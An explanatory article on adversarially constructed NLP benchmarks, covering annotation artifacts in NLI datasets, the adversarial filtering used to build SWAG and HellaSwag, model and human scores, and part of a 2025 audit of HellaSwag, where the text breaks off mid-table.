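# Benchmarks built to defeat current models: adversarial filtering and human-written attack rounds

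## Why test sets began to be built against models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key that researchers use to compare AI models by the share of questions each one answers correctly. An ordinary benchmark takes its questions from exams, websites or paid writers, without regard to how any particular model will do on them. Since 2018, several research groups have instead chosen a model and kept only the questions it gets wrong (or, in a multiple-choice test, only the wrong options that fool it). The chosen model is called the adversary model. Researchers first did this on a large scale with tests of everyday language understanding, and the makers of some expert-level exams now do it with the strongest commercial models.

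### How a model can pass without the skill

Researchers usually test a model that learns from examples by collecting items through a single process and dividing them into a training split and a test split. They don't use the test split until development is over, and then they report the model's score on it as an estimate of how well the system generalises, as Potts (2020) explains in *Adversarial testing*, a set of Stanford lecture slides. That estimate only covers further items from the same process. If the process leaves an accidental pattern in the training split, the same pattern appears in the test split, and a model that has learned only that pattern scores well on both.

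The best-documented case comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." It leaves open whether "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", so that pair is labeled "neutral".

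The example comes from the instructions given to about 2,500 online workers for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Each worker received a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. The resulting Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has 550,152 training pairs, 10,000 development pairs and 10,000 test pairs. This procedure made the labels almost evenly balanced, so a program that always gives the most common label is right about 34% of the time.

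Two groups tested whether a classifier could label natural language inference (NLI) examples from the hypothesis alone. This should be nearly impossible, because the correct label depends on the premise. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts a caption about running dogs but follows from one about two cats on a sofa. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on the hypotheses, using only single words and word pairs as features. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test split correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural sentence encoder and got 69.00%. On MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI that draws its premises from fiction, letters and other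 genres, both groups' classifiers scored between 52% and 56%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Such a classifier is called a hypothesis-only baseline, and Poliak and colleagues argued that every new NLI model should have to beat one.

The information came from the workers' habits. Gururangan and colleagues named such traces annotation artifacts: accidental patterns in a dataset that give away the right answer without the intended skill. Poliak and colleagues scored each word $w$ by the share of its occurrences that carry a given label $l$,

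$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(w,l)}{\mathrm{count}(w)},$$

and found that "Nobody" occurred 52 times in their count, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" scored 0.88 for contradiction over 108 occurrences, presumably because the captions describe people doing things and the quickest way to contradict an activity is to put the person to sleep. "Cat" also pointed to contradiction, which Gururangan and colleagues put down to the many dog photos. Neutral hypotheses tended to be long and to add a purpose or a cause. Entailed ones were short and used generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors", both of which appear in the model answer from the instructions, so the instructions themselves had probably primed the workers. The cues have not gone away: *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never"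 as the strongest signs of contradiction.

A high hypothesis-only score suggests an artifact but doesn't always prove one. Poliak and colleagues ran their baseline on ten datasets, and on six it clearly beat always guessing the most common label. On one of the six it also beat the best published system, 86.57% to 80.6%. But that dataset asks, among other things, whether a participant in an event was sentient, and a language model may fairly use world knowledge to guess that "experts" were and "the campaign" was not. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written on request. Having a language model write the hypotheses doesn't remove the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), two classifiers trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 64% and 72% on SNLI, and 82% and 88%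 on pairs written by GPT-4.

To test how much the leading NLI models owed to these cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test split into Easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and Hard items, which it got wrong. The best of the three models they re-trained scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard. They concluded that the field had overestimated its progress, which seems right, but 72.7% is still about twice what guessing would give, so the model was making some use of the premise. Part of the drop also comes from how the Hard items were selected. The classifier was in effect already an adversary model, and any model that shares some of its biases will score lower on the items it failed than its overall ability warrants.

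Gururangan and colleagues warned against expecting too much from removing the Easy items from the training data as well. If every contradiction that contains "no" is removed, the word occurs mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue against contradiction instead. Models can also learn real inferences from some Easy items, such as that a dog is an animal. The fault lies in how the cues are distributed across labels, not in any single item, and Gururangan and colleagues thought that balancing the cues might work better than deleting them.

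### Filtering by algorithm, and writing against a live model

Dataset builders nevertheless tried to remove the artifacts from the data itself. *HypoNLI* (2020) names the two methods they had adopted, filtering the data and changing how people write it.

Adversarial filtering is the automatic method. The builders start with far more candidate items than they need, train a model on one portion and run it on the rest. They replace the items or wrong answers that the model finds easy with harder ones from the surplus, split the data again, and repeat until the model does little better than chance. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) named the procedure in *Swag*, where they used it to build a multiple-choice test of what happens next in a video. The method is useful because nobody has to know in advance what the artifacts are, as long as some model can find them, but any artifact that the filtering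 model cannot find stays in the data.

In human-and-model-in-the-loop collection, a person replaces the filter. For NLI, a writer receives a premise and a target label, writes a hypothesis to fit them, and immediately sees a model's answer. If the model is right, the writer tries again. If it is wrong, other people check the label, and the writer earns a reward once they confirm it. This check matters because the easiest way to "beat" a model is to mislabel a sentence. A round is one cycle of collecting items against a fixed model. Usually the organisers then retrain the model on the new items and open another round against the improved version, as in *Adversarial NLI* (2019).

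Adversarial filtering and human-written attack rounds both produce new items, while automatic perturbation, often called "adversarial examples", alters existing inputs. In image recognition, an attacker adds noise too faint for a person to notice. The picture still shows the same thing, so the original label is still correct, and a model that changes its answer has made a mistake. In text, changing a single word can change what a sentence means, so the original label may no longer be correct. A perturbed test also has the same coverage and gaps as the original dataset, whereas a person writing new items can include subjects that no earlier item covered.

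### Forerunners

Using a model to choose wrong answers predates the 2018 findings. Zweig and Burges (2012), in *A Challenge Set for Advancing Language Modeling*, wanted a test that could not be solved by n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words just before it. They took 1,040 sentences from five Sherlock Holmes novels, blanked out one uncommon word in each, and had an n-gram model propose replacements that suited the neighbouring words. If the model rated the original word above all its proposals, they dropped the sentence. Human judges then picked four proposals as the wrong options, or distractors, for each multiple-choice question. A person outside the project got 91% on a sample of 100 questions, where guessing gives 20%.

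The model that had supplied the distractors scored 31%, while other n-gram models scored 34% to 39%. Some of the difficulty was therefore specific to that model, and Zweig and Burges acknowledged a bias against it. The selection procedure also favoured distractors that predicted the following word well, so a program that chose whichever option predicted it worst was right about 38% of the time. Zweig and Burges combined this rule with one other positional score and reached 43%, higher than any straightforward n-gram model.

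In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) altered SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, by adding to each paragraph one sentence that resembled the question without answering it. For a question about a quarterback in Super Bowl XXXIII, the added sentence mentioned a "Jeff Dean" in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Rules generated the sentences, crowd workers corrected the grammar, and a program kept the approved version that produced the model's worst answer. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People lost only 3.4 points when the added sentence was chosen at random from the approved ones.

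The closest precursor to writing test examples against a live model was a contest described in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017). "Builder" teams submitted systems that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and "breaker" teams altered sentences slightly so that a system would get one version right and the other wrong. A breaker might change "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", hoping the system would read "mad" as a complaint. The breakers could study the systems' earlier outputs but could not test their sentences on a live model. Each of the six systems made this kind of error on 24% to 29% of the pairs. Ettinger and colleagues also found some of the breakers' labels questionable and recommended that outsiders check disputed labels in future.

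### Better measurement and better training

People build datasets against a model for two reasons. The first is to measure a skill more accurately than older test sets did. The second is to collect training examples that make a model more robust, meaning less likely to fail on new kinds of input.

Showing that a test is a better measure takes different evidence from showing that its items make good training data. For the first claim, the test's makers must show that people can still do the items, that the answer key is sound, and that models which played no part in selecting the items rank in a sensible order. For the second, they must fine-tune a model on the items (train an already pretrained model further on examples of one task) and then try it on an out-of-distribution test, whose items come from a different source or process.

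Jia and Liang's experiments show that adversarial examples can be useful for testing models but much less useful for training them. The sentences they added to test paragraphs exposed a weakness in every model they tried. Training a model on similar sentences raised its score on the adversarial test from 34.8 to 70.4 and lowered its score on the original questions by less than a point. Jia and Liang then moved the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and changed the fake answers, replacing "Jeff Dean" with "Charles Babbage", for example. On this version, the retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for a model without that training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject a few names.

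Conversely, a set of items could be too skewed against one model to rank others fairly and still contain useful training examples. Potts points out that when a system fails an adversarial test, the fault may lie in the system or in its training data. A model whose training data lacked a certain construction may need only a few examples to learn it, and a low score alone does not distinguish that model from one that could not learn the construction at all.

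### A gap in skill or a quirk of one model

When the adversary model gets an item wrong, the cause may be a gap in skill that other models share, or a quirk of that one model's architecture or training run. The item enters the dataset in either case.

Jia and Liang attacked reading models with grammatical sentences and with strings of ten English words, which a search procedure adjusted to make the model's answer as bad as possible. Strings tuned against a single Match-LSTM model cut its score from 71.4 to 7.6, but left three other systems at 54 to 61, down from their usual 75 to 80. Grammatical sentences chosen against the same Match-LSTM cut its score to 27.3 and the other three to between 33 and 41, so most of that damage carried over. In the film-review contest, Ettinger and colleagues also found that most of the successful pairs tended to break several systems together. Judged by the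 error rate they caused in the target model, the word strings were the better attack, although much more of their effect was specific to that model.

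## SWAG (2018): filtering machine-written wrong answers

SWAG (Situations With Adversarial Generations) is a multiple-choice test about what happens next in a video. Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built it with adversarial filtering. Each question describes a scene in one sentence and gives the subject of the next, and the model must choose the best of four endings. One question begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". In the wrong endings, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll, smiles with someone to the music, or watches dancers from the crowd.

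The right endings come from real pairs of consecutive captions for YouTube clips and films. Zellers and colleagues left out film captions more than 25 seconds apart. A parser then split the second caption in each pair into its subject and its verb phrase, which became the right answer. The test doesn't use the videos themselves.

The wrong endings were the difficult part. People who write wrong answers leave traces like those Gururangan and colleagues had found in SNLI, so Zellers and colleagues had a language model write the wrong endings. But a classifier may then learn to tell human writing from machine writing instead of learning which ending makes sense. Zellers and colleagues first tried simple rules based on a language model's scores, as earlier builders of sentence-completion tests had done. Programs could still exploit flaws in the result, so the researchers developed adversarial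 filtering.

### What it means for a dataset to be adversarial

Zellers and colleagues began with a definition. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a dataset of $N$ items $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. Let $f$ be a family of classifiers, meaning one architecture whose parameters $\theta$ can take any values, and let $L$ be a loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. They define the error of the family on the dataset as

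$$I(\mathcal{D}, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_{\theta_i^{\star}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big), \qquad \theta_i^{\star} = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\theta} L\big(f_\theta, \mathcal{D} \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big).$$

We train the classifier $f$ on all items but one and measure its error on the item left out. We repeat this for every item and average the errors. The dataset is adversarial with respect to $f$ if we expect this average to be high.

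This definition sets a stricter condition than Jia and Liang's attack did, where a model could fail simply because its training data contained no altered paragraphs. Here, a classifier must fail on the test item even after training on items that went through the same filter.

Under this definition, though, a dataset can be adversarial to word-counting classifiers and easy for every other kind. The definition also doesn't require the questions to have good answers. Randomly shuffling any dataset's answer key would make $I$ high for every family of classifiers, so people have to check the items separately.

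Nobody can maximise $I$ directly either. The builder must choose a few wrong endings for each of tens of thousands of contexts, with no gradient to follow. The choices also interact, because an ending chosen for one context becomes training data for the others. The algorithm instead works towards a high $I$ through many small swaps.

### The algorithm, step by step

1. A language model writes 1,023 different wrong endings for each context.
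2. The program assigns nine of them to the context and keeps the other 1,014 in reserve.
3. It splits the contexts at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
4. It trains a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
5. In the test part, it looks for easy endings: assigned wrong endings that the classifier scores below the real one. For each context it swaps up to two of them for reserve endings with higher scores.
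6. It returns to step 3 with a new random split, and stops when the process has converged.

The language model in step 1 was an LSTM, a neural network that reads text one word at a time. Zellers and colleagues trained it on books and then on the video captions. They trained five copies on different portions of the captions, so that no copy had seen the real endings of the contexts it wrote for. They also avoided beam search, a common method for finding a language model's most probable output, because it produces unusually predictable sentences that a classifier can easily tell from human ones.

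In this example swap, the context is "The mixer creams the butter. Sugar", and the endings come from an illustration in the SWAG paper. The scores are invented, and a higher score means the classifier rates the ending as more likely to be real.

| Ending | Status | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| is added to the mixing bowl | real | 0.60 |
| is put on top of the vegetables | assigned | 0.66 |
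| is using a red sponge to add eggs and parsley | assigned | 0.35 |
| is putting vegetable fruits | assigned | 0.10 |
| is placed in the oven | in reserve | 0.72 |

Suppose the other six assigned endings all score above 0.60. The red sponge and the vegetable fruits are then the two easy endings, since both score below the real one. The program replaces "is putting vegetable fruits" with "is placed in the oven", and it can then replace the red sponge ending too. Seven of the nine endings fooled the classifier before the swap, but the finished question will contain only three wrong endings, so each one has to be hard by itself.

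A reserve ending that scored 0.40 would also have been valid, because the rule only requires a replacement to score higher than the ending it replaces. It would still have been easy, and a later iteration could have removed it.

The program has to repeat this process because the classifier changes. In the next iteration, the sugar context has a four-in-five chance of landing in the training part, where "is placed in the oven" serves as an example of machine writing. If the language model writes many similar endings, the classifier can learn the pattern and spot them easily in other contexts. A context lands in the test part once every five iterations on average, or about 28 times in 140 iterations. That allows at most about 56 swaps per context, so the program needs a large reserve of endings.

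### Why the filter looked only at style

The classifier in step 4 was an ensemble of four small models. Zellers and colleagues chose them to pick up features of wording that should have no bearing on what happens next in a video:

- A multilayer perceptron, which is a simple neural network, received the lengths of the context and the ending, together with perplexities, which measure how surprising a text is to the language model. It also received the probability of the ending's last word, because the language model stopped after 25 tokens (words or punctuation marks) and sometimes left a sentence unfinished.
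- A bag-of-words model averaged the word vectors of the second sentence, ignoring their order.
- A convolutional network looked at runs of two to five words in the second sentence.
- A bidirectional LSTM read the second sentence with parts of speech in place of all but the 100 most common words, so it saw mostly grammar.

Another small network combined the four models. Only the perceptron received any information about the first sentence, and that was limited to lengths and perplexities, so the ensemble could do little to detect whether an ending fitted the scene.

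Zellers and colleagues considered also filtering out endings that are unlikely in any scene, such as riding a horse "using a hose". A model can reject these without reading the context, so they could be called artifacts too. The researchers left them in and described this as the more conservative choice. That seems reasonable, because a filter that could judge plausibility would replace every absurd ending with a more sensible one. After enough iterations, many of the "wrong" answers would describe things that could well happen next.

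The ensemble's accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance over roughly 140 iterations. To save time, the first 100 iterations used only the perceptron. The full ensemble's accuracy dropped substantially only after the other three models were added, so endings selected to be hard for one small classifier were not automatically hard for the others.

### The human check

Zellers and colleagues then hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. For each context, a worker saw the real ending and five of the nine machine-written endings that had survived the filter. The worker marked each ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best and second best.

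| Worker's judgement | Real endings | Machine-written endings |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 53.5% | 9.3% |
| Second best | 20.2% | 15.9% |
| Likely | 80.3% | 33.3% |
| Unlikely | 19.0% | 57.5% |
| Gibberish | 0.7% | 9.1% |

A question entered the dataset if the worker ranked the real ending in the top two, which happened 73.7% of the time. Its wrong answers came from the machine-written endings, excluding gibberish and the one the worker ranked highest. When a worker ranked a machine-written ending first and the real one second, Zellers and colleagues added another question, only to the training data, with the machine-written ending as the right answer. These make up 25,618 of the 113,557 questions. The dataset cost $23,000, or about 20 cents a question.

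This check probably left some questions with a distractor that a reasonable person would accept. Only one worker judged each context after the first 1,000. When several workers judged the same endings, pairs of them agreed 72% of the time on whether an ending was best, second best or neither, and 64% of the time on whether it was likely, unlikely or gibberish. Workers also called a third of the machine-written endings likely, an average of between one and two of the five in each context, and the rule removed only the favourite. The rule also biases measured human accuracy upward, because it dropped the contexts in which a person had ranked the real ending low.

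### The first scores

The finished dataset has about 73,000 questions for training, 20,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. Zellers and colleagues kept the answers to the test questions private. To measure human performance, they gave 100 questions to five Mechanical Turk workers and to the paper's first author. One worker scored 82.8%, the first author scored 85.0%, and the majority answer of the five workers was correct 88.0% of the time.

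Zellers and colleagues ran each model with the whole question and, where its design allowed, with only part of it. Runs on part of the question play the same role as the hypothesis-only baselines for NLI. These are test scores for models that trained only on questions with real endings as the right answer:

| Model | Ending only | Second sentence only | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
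| fastText | 26.9% | 27.8% | 28.0% |
| LSTM with GloVe | 31.8% | 32.4% | 43.6% |
| LSTM with ELMo | 42.9% | 46.7% | 50.6% |
| ESIM with ELMo | not run | 45.7% | 59.2% |

fastText is the classifier that had done so well on SNLI without the premises. On SWAG it did barely better than guessing, so the filter had removed the cruder cues it was meant to remove.

The ELMo results are less reassuring, because an LSTM with ELMo picked the right ending 42.9% of the time when it saw only the four endings. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, while ELMo takes its word vectors from a large pretrained language model and adjusts them to the surrounding sentence. The filtering had not used any ELMo model. Some of this accuracy may be legitimate, since an ending like the one with the horse and the hose is unlikely in any scene. But the same LSTM with GloVe got only 31.8%, so the stronger word vectors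 evidently captured something in the endings that simpler features did not.

ESIM with ELMo, an NLI model retrained on SWAG, was the best system at 59.2%. Some of its mistakes seem to reflect a lack of world knowledge. Given a scene in which an old man is riding a small bumper car, it assigned a 77% probability that several people next "get in the parking lot" and only 7% that they "get stuck with other bumper cars".

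Zellers and colleagues took 100 validation questions that this model had answered wrongly and asked five workers to compare the right ending with the model's choice. The workers preferred the right ending 94% of the time. Just over half of the reasons they gave were that the right ending fitted the situation better. About a third were that the model's choice was malformed or implausible in any situation, which people can judge without the context. Another 12% were that both endings seemed equally likely.

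Zellers and colleagues wrote that subtle artifacts probably remained, because the filter had used only stylistic features, mostly from the second sentence. They suggested running the filter again when better models arrived. They also argued that the gap between 59% and 88% showed that solving the dataset would take more than exploiting artifacts. That argument was weak, because the gap reflected only the limits of mid-2018 models, and a stronger model might have closed it by finding more artifacts.

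### BERT reaches 86%

A stronger model arrived almost at once. Metz (2018), in *Finally, a machine that can finish your sentence*, dated the release of SWAG to August 2018 and that of BERT, from Google, to two months later. BERT is a neural network that had learned to fill in missing words in books and in Wikipedia. To adapt it to SWAG, its developers joined the context to each of the four endings in turn, and the network turned each combination into a vector $C_i$. Fine-tuning added only one new vector, $V$, and the probability of ending $i$ was

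$$P_i = \frac{e^{V \cdot C_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{V \cdot C_j}}.$$

*BERT* (2018) reports that the larger version of its model scored 86.3% on the test split after three passes through the training questions, 27.1 points above ESIM with ELMo. GPT, a pretrained model from OpenAI, scored 78.0%. An early version of the BERT paper, reproduced in Potts's *Analysis methods in NLP*, adds that the makers of SWAG scored the test answers against a hidden key, so the result doesn't come from tuning on the test questions. BERT scored above the single expert (85.0%) and just below the five workers (88.0%). The human scores are based on only 100 questions, so their standard error is about three points and the remaining 1.7-point gap means little.

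This is consistent with the definition of an adversarial dataset, since SWAG was adversarial with respect to four small style classifiers and BERT belongs to a different family. But the score does not show how BERT achieved it. BERT may have learned what tends to happen next in ordinary scenes, or it may have learned to recognise the LSTM's writing, since the wrong endings in tens of thousands of training questions all came from that source. Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute, granted that BERT had passed his lab's test but held that machines were still a long way from human common sense, according to Pulse's *Finally, a machine that can finish your sentence*, a fuller printing of Metz's article. To find out which explanation was right, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, examined what BERT had learned from SWAG and built a new dataset with BERT itself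 as the filter.

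## HellaSwag (2019): the same method with stronger models

### What BERT had learned from SWAG

Zellers and colleagues first varied the number of SWAG questions that BERT could train on. With only 64, it beat ESIM with ELMo, which reached 59% accuracy after training on all 73,000. But BERT needed more than 16,000 to come close to human accuracy, and its accuracy then levelled off. A model that was already good at predicting everyday events shouldn't need to train on thousands of multiple-choice questions, so BERT was probably learning something about the dataset itself.

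To find out what, the researchers removed or scrambled parts of the questions and retrained BERT on each altered version. Without the context, BERT picked the right ending 74.8% of the time, down from 86.7% on intact questions. When they kept the context but shuffled the words in each ending, its accuracy fell by less than ten points, although it had never seen scrambled text in pretraining. When they removed the context and shuffled the endings, it scored 60.4%, slightly more than ESIM with ELMo had scored on intact questions. Zellers and colleagues concluded that models like BERT are "rapid surface learners", which pick up the statistical patterns of a particular dataset during fine-tuning.

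Because they retrained BERT for each version, the 74.8% measures how much the endings alone reveal about the correct answer. BERT may have relied on the endings less when it also had the context, but the context added only 12 points. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) had already raised the question of whether high scores on SWAG and similar tests show that a system has common sense.

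### Why the generator limits the filter

The SWAG paper suggested in 2018 running the filter again once better models arrived. Zellers and colleagues tried this with BERT-Large, the bigger of Google's two BERT models, as the filter. They used video captions from ActivityNet, one of SWAG's two sources, and compared wrong endings generated by OpenAI's GPT, which they had fine-tuned on the captions, with those generated by SWAG's old LSTM. In each iteration they restarted BERT-Large from its pretrained state, fine-tuned it on the training split and measured how often it picked the real ending out of four on the test split.

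With the LSTM's endings, BERT's accuracy stopped falling at about 75%, however many swaps the program made. With GPT's endings, it fell below 30%, compared with 25% for guessing.

A filter can only choose among the endings the generator has produced. Suppose 95 of every 100 LSTM endings contain a subtle oddity that BERT can learn to detect. A reserve of 1,000 endings still holds 50 without it, and the program will swap those in. But the program then retrains BERT on the new selection, and if those 50 share another oddity, BERT learns to detect that one instead. The process stalls when BERT can recognise every kind of ending in the reserve. SWAG's original filter had reached chance level with the same generator only because its four small classifiers could not detect the oddities that BERT could.

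A generator can also be too good, because endings as sensible as a person's would no longer be wrong answers. The method therefore needs a generator that makes mistakes people can spot but the filter can't detect. Zellers and colleagues varied the length of the text to find where this happens, which they called the "Goldilocks zone".

### Longer endings from WikiHow

HellaSwag kept the ActivityNet captions, dropped SWAG's film captions and added 80,000 passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. Their subjects range from making an origami owl to surviving a bank robbery. In each WikiHow question, a model reads up to three sentences of advice and picks the passage that continues it. One passage recommends blaming technology for unfinished homework, and the correct ending adds that most people, including the teacher, have had such setbacks.

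GPT wrote the wrong endings and BERT-Large filtered them. On WikiHow, BERT started at between 70% and 90%, and the level to which filtering could bring it down depended on the length of the endings:

| Length of WikiHow endings | BERT-Large's accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|
| One sentence | 35% |
| Two sentences | 40% |
| Three sentences | 50% |

A longer ending gives GPT more chances to make a mistake that BERT can detect. It also gives people more chances to detect one, which is desirable, so Zellers and colleagues settled on two sentences. GPT produced fewer convincing endings at this length, so they relaxed the procedure a little and had the program assign five endings to each WikiHow context at a time, compared with nine for ActivityNet.

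They then compared people with BERT on the filtered questions:

| Source | Average length of an ending | BERT-Large | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet | 13 tokens | 25.5% | 60% |
| WikiHow | 41 tokens | 41.1% | 93.5% |

On ActivityNet, the filter made the questions too hard even for people, who got four in ten wrong, while BERT scored at chance. SWAG's filter had selected endings almost entirely by style, but this one was a strong language model that could also select endings that suited the scene. The endings were only 13 tokens long, and at that length GPT often wrote ones that people found as likely as the real ending.

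Human workers fixed this over several rounds. As with SWAG, each worker saw the real ending and five machine-written ones. After each round, the program kept the three wrong endings that workers liked least and replaced the other two, so that a second worker would not see an ending that had confused the first. The program weighted each worker's judgements by how often that worker had previously been right, and Zellers and colleagues dismissed workers who tended to prefer the machine's endings. Workers still disliked some real captions, whatever the alternatives were, so the team kept only the contexts on which workers were most likely to pick the real ending, 25,000 from ActivityNet and 45,000 from WikiHow.

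Human accuracy on ActivityNet rose to 94%. BERT's also rose, to 51.7% on the finished test split, because many of the endings that people had thrown out had also fooled BERT. Longer fine-tuning on the final dataset may account for some of BERT's rise. Filtering by people therefore partly undoes filtering by model, and the finished questions are a compromise between the two.

The reported human accuracy for the whole dataset is 95.6%. It is based on 200 questions per source, with the majority vote of five workers as the answer, so its standard error is about one point. Like SWAG's human score, it is somewhat inflated, because the contexts that confused workers had already been removed. *PerCoR* (2025), a paper on a similar Persian test, reports 90% human accuracy on 200 HellaSwag questions.

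### The adversary comes first

Each question carries a category, such as "Shaving" or "Sharpening knives", and half of the test questions come from categories that are absent from the training split. Zellers and colleagues fine-tuned every model on HellaSwag's own training questions and obtained these test scores:

| Model | All questions | Familiar categories | New categories | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
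|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 31.6% | 32.9% | 30.2% | 28.4% | 33.3% |
| LSTM with ELMo | 31.4% | 32.8% | 30.0% | 33.3% | 30.4% |
| ESIM with ELMo | 33.3% | 34.2% | 32.3% | 36.6% | 31.5% |
| BERT-Base | 40.5% | 42.8% | 38.3% | 45.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT | 41.7% | 44.0% | 39.3% | 43.8% | 40.5% |
| BERT-Large | 47.3% | 49.7% | 45.0% | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| People | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 96.5% |

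BERT-Large ranked first on HellaSwag even though it was the adversary model. With some other datasets, choosing items against a model has lowered its rank. ESIM with ELMo was not used in the filtering, but it still fell from 59% on SWAG to 33.3% on HellaSwag. Zellers and colleagues inferred that a dataset adversarial to BERT had become adversarial to every other model they could try. The most likely reason is that BERT-Large could spot machine-written text in every way the weaker models could. We can therefore infer little from the ranking about how a stronger model would do.

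BERT's mistakes often came from matching words. For the homework passage, it gave 61.5% probability to a nonsensical ending full of technology, about flying at high speed on a plane and a laptop that won't charge, and 29.1% to the right ending. For a video in which a man explains how to sharpen a knife with a stone, it gave nearly all the probability to an ending in which he uses the knife to smooth the stone.

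Zellers and colleagues also tested whether models trained on one dataset could answer questions from the other. A BERT-Large trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag's validation questions, 12 points below one trained on HellaSwag. On the WikiHow part it scored 28%, hardly better than guessing. They took this as a sign that solving SWAG had required little common sense. They may be right, but an unfamiliar format could explain some of the drop, because SWAG contains no how-to articles and its endings are far shorter. In the other direction, a model trained on HellaSwag scored 15 points lower on SWAG than one trained on SWAG. It still scored 69% on SWAG's film captions, a source it had never trained on, so its training carried over to some new material.

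### A forecast of a billion hours

Zellers and colleagues wanted to estimate how long HellaSwag would stay difficult. They could not test future models, so they weakened the filter. They built several versions of the WikiHow questions, each with a different filter and none with a human check, and tested BERT-Large on all of them. Filtering with SWAG's style classifiers barely lowered its accuracy. On the questions filtered with BERT-Base, BERT-Large scored 63%, even though it has three times as many parameters as BERT-Base.

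They found this encouraging, since a model stronger than the filter improved without solving the task, but the result also supports a gloomier reading. BERT-Large had scored about 41% on the WikiHow questions it had filtered itself, so being one size larger than the filter raised accuracy by more than 20 points. BERT-Base and BERT-Large were also trained on the same text by the same method, and a model with different training could be expected to gain more.

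The HellaSwag paper also estimated how much computing it would take to reach human accuracy. The researchers converted each known model's pretraining time into hours on one graphics card, the RTX 2080 Ti, and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of those hours. The line reached human accuracy at $10^9$ hours, or more than 100,000 years on a single card. They called the estimate rough and said it assumed no improvement in algorithms or hardware.

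On the leaderboard kept by Zellers and colleagues, BERT-Large's 47.3% dates from 19 May 2019. On 25 July, RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook AI had trained for longer on more text, scored 85.2%. This closed almost four-fifths of the gap between BERT-Large and human accuracy in under ten weeks, at a time when no one was spending close to a billion GPU-hours on a language model. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) reports 93.9% for a model trained on several commonsense datasets together. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) reports 95.3% for GPT-4 and 85.5% for GPT-3.5. The difference between GPT-4 and human accuracy is well within the margin of error.

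The forecast was a poor guide to how long the benchmark would stay hard. These scores don't strictly refute it, though, because algorithms and hardware improved, and OpenAI did not disclose how much computing GPT-4 used.

The order of difficulty between the two sources also reversed. BERT-Large scored lower on WikiHow than on ActivityNet, but RoBERTa scored 90.9% on WikiHow and 74.6% on ActivityNet, and GPT-4 scored 98.0% and 90.1%. People already found WikiHow easier, presumably because a longer ending contains more mistakes to catch, and stronger models seem to have gained the same advantage. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the models detect mistakes about the world or only traces of GPT's style.

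Unlike BERT, GPT-4 was given ten solved examples in its prompt and was not fine-tuned on the task, so it had much less opportunity to learn patterns in the generator's writing. However, the web text it was trained on could have included HellaSwag questions.

### How researchers use HellaSwag now

The test answers were private, but the validation questions and answers are public. Most researchers have always scored their models on the validation set, as Zellers and colleagues noted when they closed the leaderboard to new entries in November 2024.

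HellaSwag is still widely used, mostly as a routine check. *RedSage* (2026) includes it among the general tests for a language model specialised in cybersecurity. *Chain-based Distillation for Effective Initialization of Variable-Sized Small Language Models* (2026) describes it as a significant challenge for language models. That is still fair for models of around a billion parameters, which mostly score between 40% and 70%, but it has not been true of the largest models for years. *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (2025) repeats the 2019 claim that the best models score below 48%, although GPT-4 had scored 95.3% two years earlier.

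### The 2025 audit

Edwin Chen of the data company Surge AI checked 300 HellaSwag questions for a blog post and found errors in 36% of them. *What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) later provided the most thorough examination, covering all 10,042 validation questions, about a third of which come from ActivityNet. It assessed whether HellaSwag has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

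They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, label every question in two rounds, first for grammar and sense and then for the soundness of the answer key. These are some of the faults it marked:

| Fault | All questions | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical context | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| Ungrammatical right ending | 6.1% | 11.7% | 3.4% |
| Ungrammatical wrong ending | 39.4% | 43.5% | 37.5% |
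| Nonsensical wrong ending | 84.5% | 71.1% | 90.9% |
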